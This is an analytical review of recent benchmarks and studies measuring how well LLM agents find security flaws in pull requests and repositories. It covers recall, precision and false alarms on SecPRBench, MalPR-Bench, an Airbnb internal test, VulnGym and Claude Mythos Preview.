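Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points. It missed 31 flaws that the plain review had found, and on 21 of these it reported nothing. According to OpenAI's *Scan code changes for security*, the tool validates plausible problems and produces an evidence-based report, so it may drop findings it can't support. The test also barred long builds and test runs, which could have made validation harder.

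Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised recall by 7.7 points on the 260 cases it completed, or by about six points if the other five count as misses. The harness found all ten concurrency flaws, while no plain review found more than six. It also found six of the flaws that every model had missed, but the reports that identified them contained 14 to 32 findings each. With either harness, the first finding was the right one in at most 54.6% of cases.

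Both results seem to be largely changes in how much the model reports. They are weak evidence about security guidance because the harnesses also differ in their budgets and working steps. The plain reviews also included some guidance, since five of the eight models received the Claude Code prompt, which has instructions to check assumptions about types, bounds, ownership and error handling. The Defending Code harness cost about ten times as much as a plain review, so a fairer test would compare it with the pooled findings of ten plain reviews, which the team didn't try.

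### False alarms and other languages

Every change in SecPRBench's main test contains a known flaw, so the test can't measure precision. Roughly three quarters of GPT-6 sol's findings didn't match the known flaw, and with the Defending Code harness the share was about nine in ten. Some of these findings may be unrecorded flaws or duplicates, and the rest are false alarms that a developer would have to read.

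The team also had the models review a repaired version of each change. The judge never credited a report on a repaired version with finding the original flaw, but the scoring rule guaranteed this, since a finding counts only if the flaw is present. When a model's only finding on the flawed change was correct, the model reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong. Models therefore respond to the repair to some extent, though they still usually report something.

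*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MalPR-Bench, a smaller benchmark of 89 vulnerable and 50 safe pull requests across eight language families. The safe ones include the complete fixes for some of the vulnerable ones. The paper's reviewer, PRGuard, uses one model call to propose a flaw and another to check it against the repository. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it blocked 49 of 63 vulnerable pull requests and wrongly blocked four of the 50 safe ones. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 43 and wrongly blocked five.

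A false positive rate of 8% is low compared with the older tests, but it would still be a problem in daily use. If one change in a hundred were flawed, PRGuard with DeepSeek would block about ten safe changes for every flawed one. Because the test included so few safe changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. It may also be lower on ordinary changes than on fixes, which involve security-sensitive code and are more likely to look suspicious.

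Chen and colleagues also found that reviewers often block a change for the wrong reason. On 31 vulnerable pull requests, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the flaw in only 16. The gap between blocking and identifying was widest for missing checks, such as code that never verifies who owns a record. CodeRabbit blocked nine of 14 such changes and identified the flaw in three, while PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked nine and identified the flaw in nine. The comparison favors PRGuard, because the team had found 12 of the 31 flaws by running it with another model. CodeRabbit identified none of the seven flaws that required reading files outside the change.

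### Flaws from one company's own records

In November 2026, two Airbnb engineers published a test on their company's private code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, took confirmed flaws from the company's bug bounty reports, outside security tests and internal reports. They used them in two ways:

- In 40 cases, the agent reviewed the pull request that introduced the flaw. A language model proposed the pull request, and one of the engineers confirmed it by hand.
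- In 49 cases, the agent searched the repository as it stood just before the fix.

The agent could read files, list folders and search file names, but it never saw the flaw's description. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the findings would have largely fixed the flaw. The engineers ran each model with their own prompts, then with GPT-5.5's revisions of those prompts. The table shows the share of flaws found.

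| Model | Pull requests | Pull requests, revised prompt | Repository | Repository, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 36.7% | 44.9% |

The samples are small. GPT-5.5's 52.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 37.5% to 67.1%, and only its lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and the engineers didn't measure whether it favoured its own findings.

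Revising the prompts produced no confirmed gain, even though the test favored the revisions. GPT-5.5 received the cases that each model had missed, along with descriptions of the flaws, and the engineers tested the new prompts on those same cases. The largest improvement was four more flaws found out of 49, which is within the range of chance.

The repository search was probably easier than it sounds. The prompt gave the agent a list of modified files to start from and worked examples of flaws common at the company. A language model had also screened the 49 cases and kept only those where it could detect the described flaw before the fix but not after it. This screening would remove flaws that a model can't recognise even from a description.

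The prompt for pull requests instructed the agent to report only problems that the change introduced, and to miss theoretical issues rather than raise false alarms. With this prompt, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reported nothing in 74% of the cases they missed, and Opus 4.7 reported nothing in 90%. When the models in SecPRBench missed a flaw, they mostly named the wrong problem instead, but five of the eight had instructions to report every plausible failure. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files, mostly when the change was small.

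All three models missed the same four kinds of flaw: mistakes in business logic and resource use, known flaws in outside libraries, leaks of data fields that only the company knows are sensitive, and attacks that pass through many services. They missed at least the second and third kinds because the code lacks the facts needed to spot them. For example, a model can't tell that a field is meant for internal use if nothing in the repository marks it that way.

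Agents do much worse when they have to locate a flaw precisely in a large repository. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a published description of a flaw and asked them to find where an attacker's input enters and where the damage happens. The best of nine combinations of model and harness found seven of the 31 hardest cases. The scoring is strict, because both locations must be within five lines of the reference. All three models were open-weight, and one of them, MiniMax M3, came last in SecPRBench.

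### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so they could secure their software, and reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners may simply have searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, had found more than 500 previously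 unknown flaws in open-source code.

The best check on this comes from curl, whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. This is only one project, and any model would find little in code whose flaws have mostly been fixed. Mozilla rated the model as good as elite human researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of flaw. This is weak evidence against the hope that stronger models will discover new types of weakness by themselves.

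Epoch AI thought the clearer gains were in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Later figures support the claim about false alarms. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. Other systems are similarly accurate. In October 2026, a published harness using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, reviewed one production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports were true.

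Such figures measure precision, but recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed. They can't be combined with results from SecPRBench, which measures recall but not precision, because a system that reports only the flaws it can prove will have high precision but may miss many others. The 90% figures also come from searching whole programs, with time to confirm each finding, rather than from reviewing single changes.

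### Do these results overtake the older comparisons?

The recall results on SecPRBench largely contradict the older tests, many of which found that prompted models could hardly tell flawed code from safe code. Some of those tests concluded that general models were unsuited to the task. A model that finds three quarters of the flaws in SecPRBench and explains their causes isn't guessing. It also has access to the surrounding code, and Risse and colleagues had identified the lack of that code as the main defect of the older tests. However, the benchmark covers only flaws that someone later found and fixed, and recall may be lower on flaws that people also tend to miss.

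The older findings about false alarms have not been overturned, because no test of these agents has measured precision on a realistic mix of changes. The results also don't show whether fine-tuning or prompting works better, because none of the tests in this section included a detector known to be fine-tuned for finding flaws, though CodeRabbit doesn't disclose its model. SecPRBench has no training data, and all eight of its models are general ones. The closest comparisons are on other tasks. Dahiya and colleagues tested Defense-LLM on single functions, and VulnLLM-R scanned whole projects.

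GLM 5.3 is open-weight and tied for first place in SecPRBench, so a team could now test the effect of fine-tuning directly by fine-tuning it on older flaw-introducing changes and comparing it with the original in the same harness. This would avoid a problem with many older comparisons, which set a small fine-tuned model against a much larger prompted one. Without more cases, the new test would reveal little about rare weakness types, because SecPRBench sorts its flaws into only four classes and the smallest has ten flaws.

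Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest retrieval, better tools, or fine-tuning on a company's own data classifications to address the flaws that all their models missed. For data fields, retrieval seems a better first choice than fine-tuning, since a list of sensitive fields would fit in a prompt and a developer could update it the same day.
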